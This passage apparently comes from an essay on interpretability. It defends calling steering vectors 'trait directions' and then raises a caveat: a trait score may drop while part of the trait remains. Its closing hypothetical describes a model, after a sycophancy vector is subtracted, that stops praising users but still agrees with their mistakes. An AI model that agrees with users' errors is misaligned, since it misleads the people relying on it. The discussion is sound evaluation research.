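The best defense of trait directions is that people's traits don't have a single mechanism either. We call someone generous because of how they behave across many situations, and a vector that reliably produced generous choices would deserve to be called a generosity vector even if other vectors worked equally well. Skeptics can accept this standard and still object that a score for the whole trait may not show which part has changed. A developer could subtract a sycophancy vector, see the sycophancy score fall, and release a model that no longer praises its users but still agrees with their mistakes.
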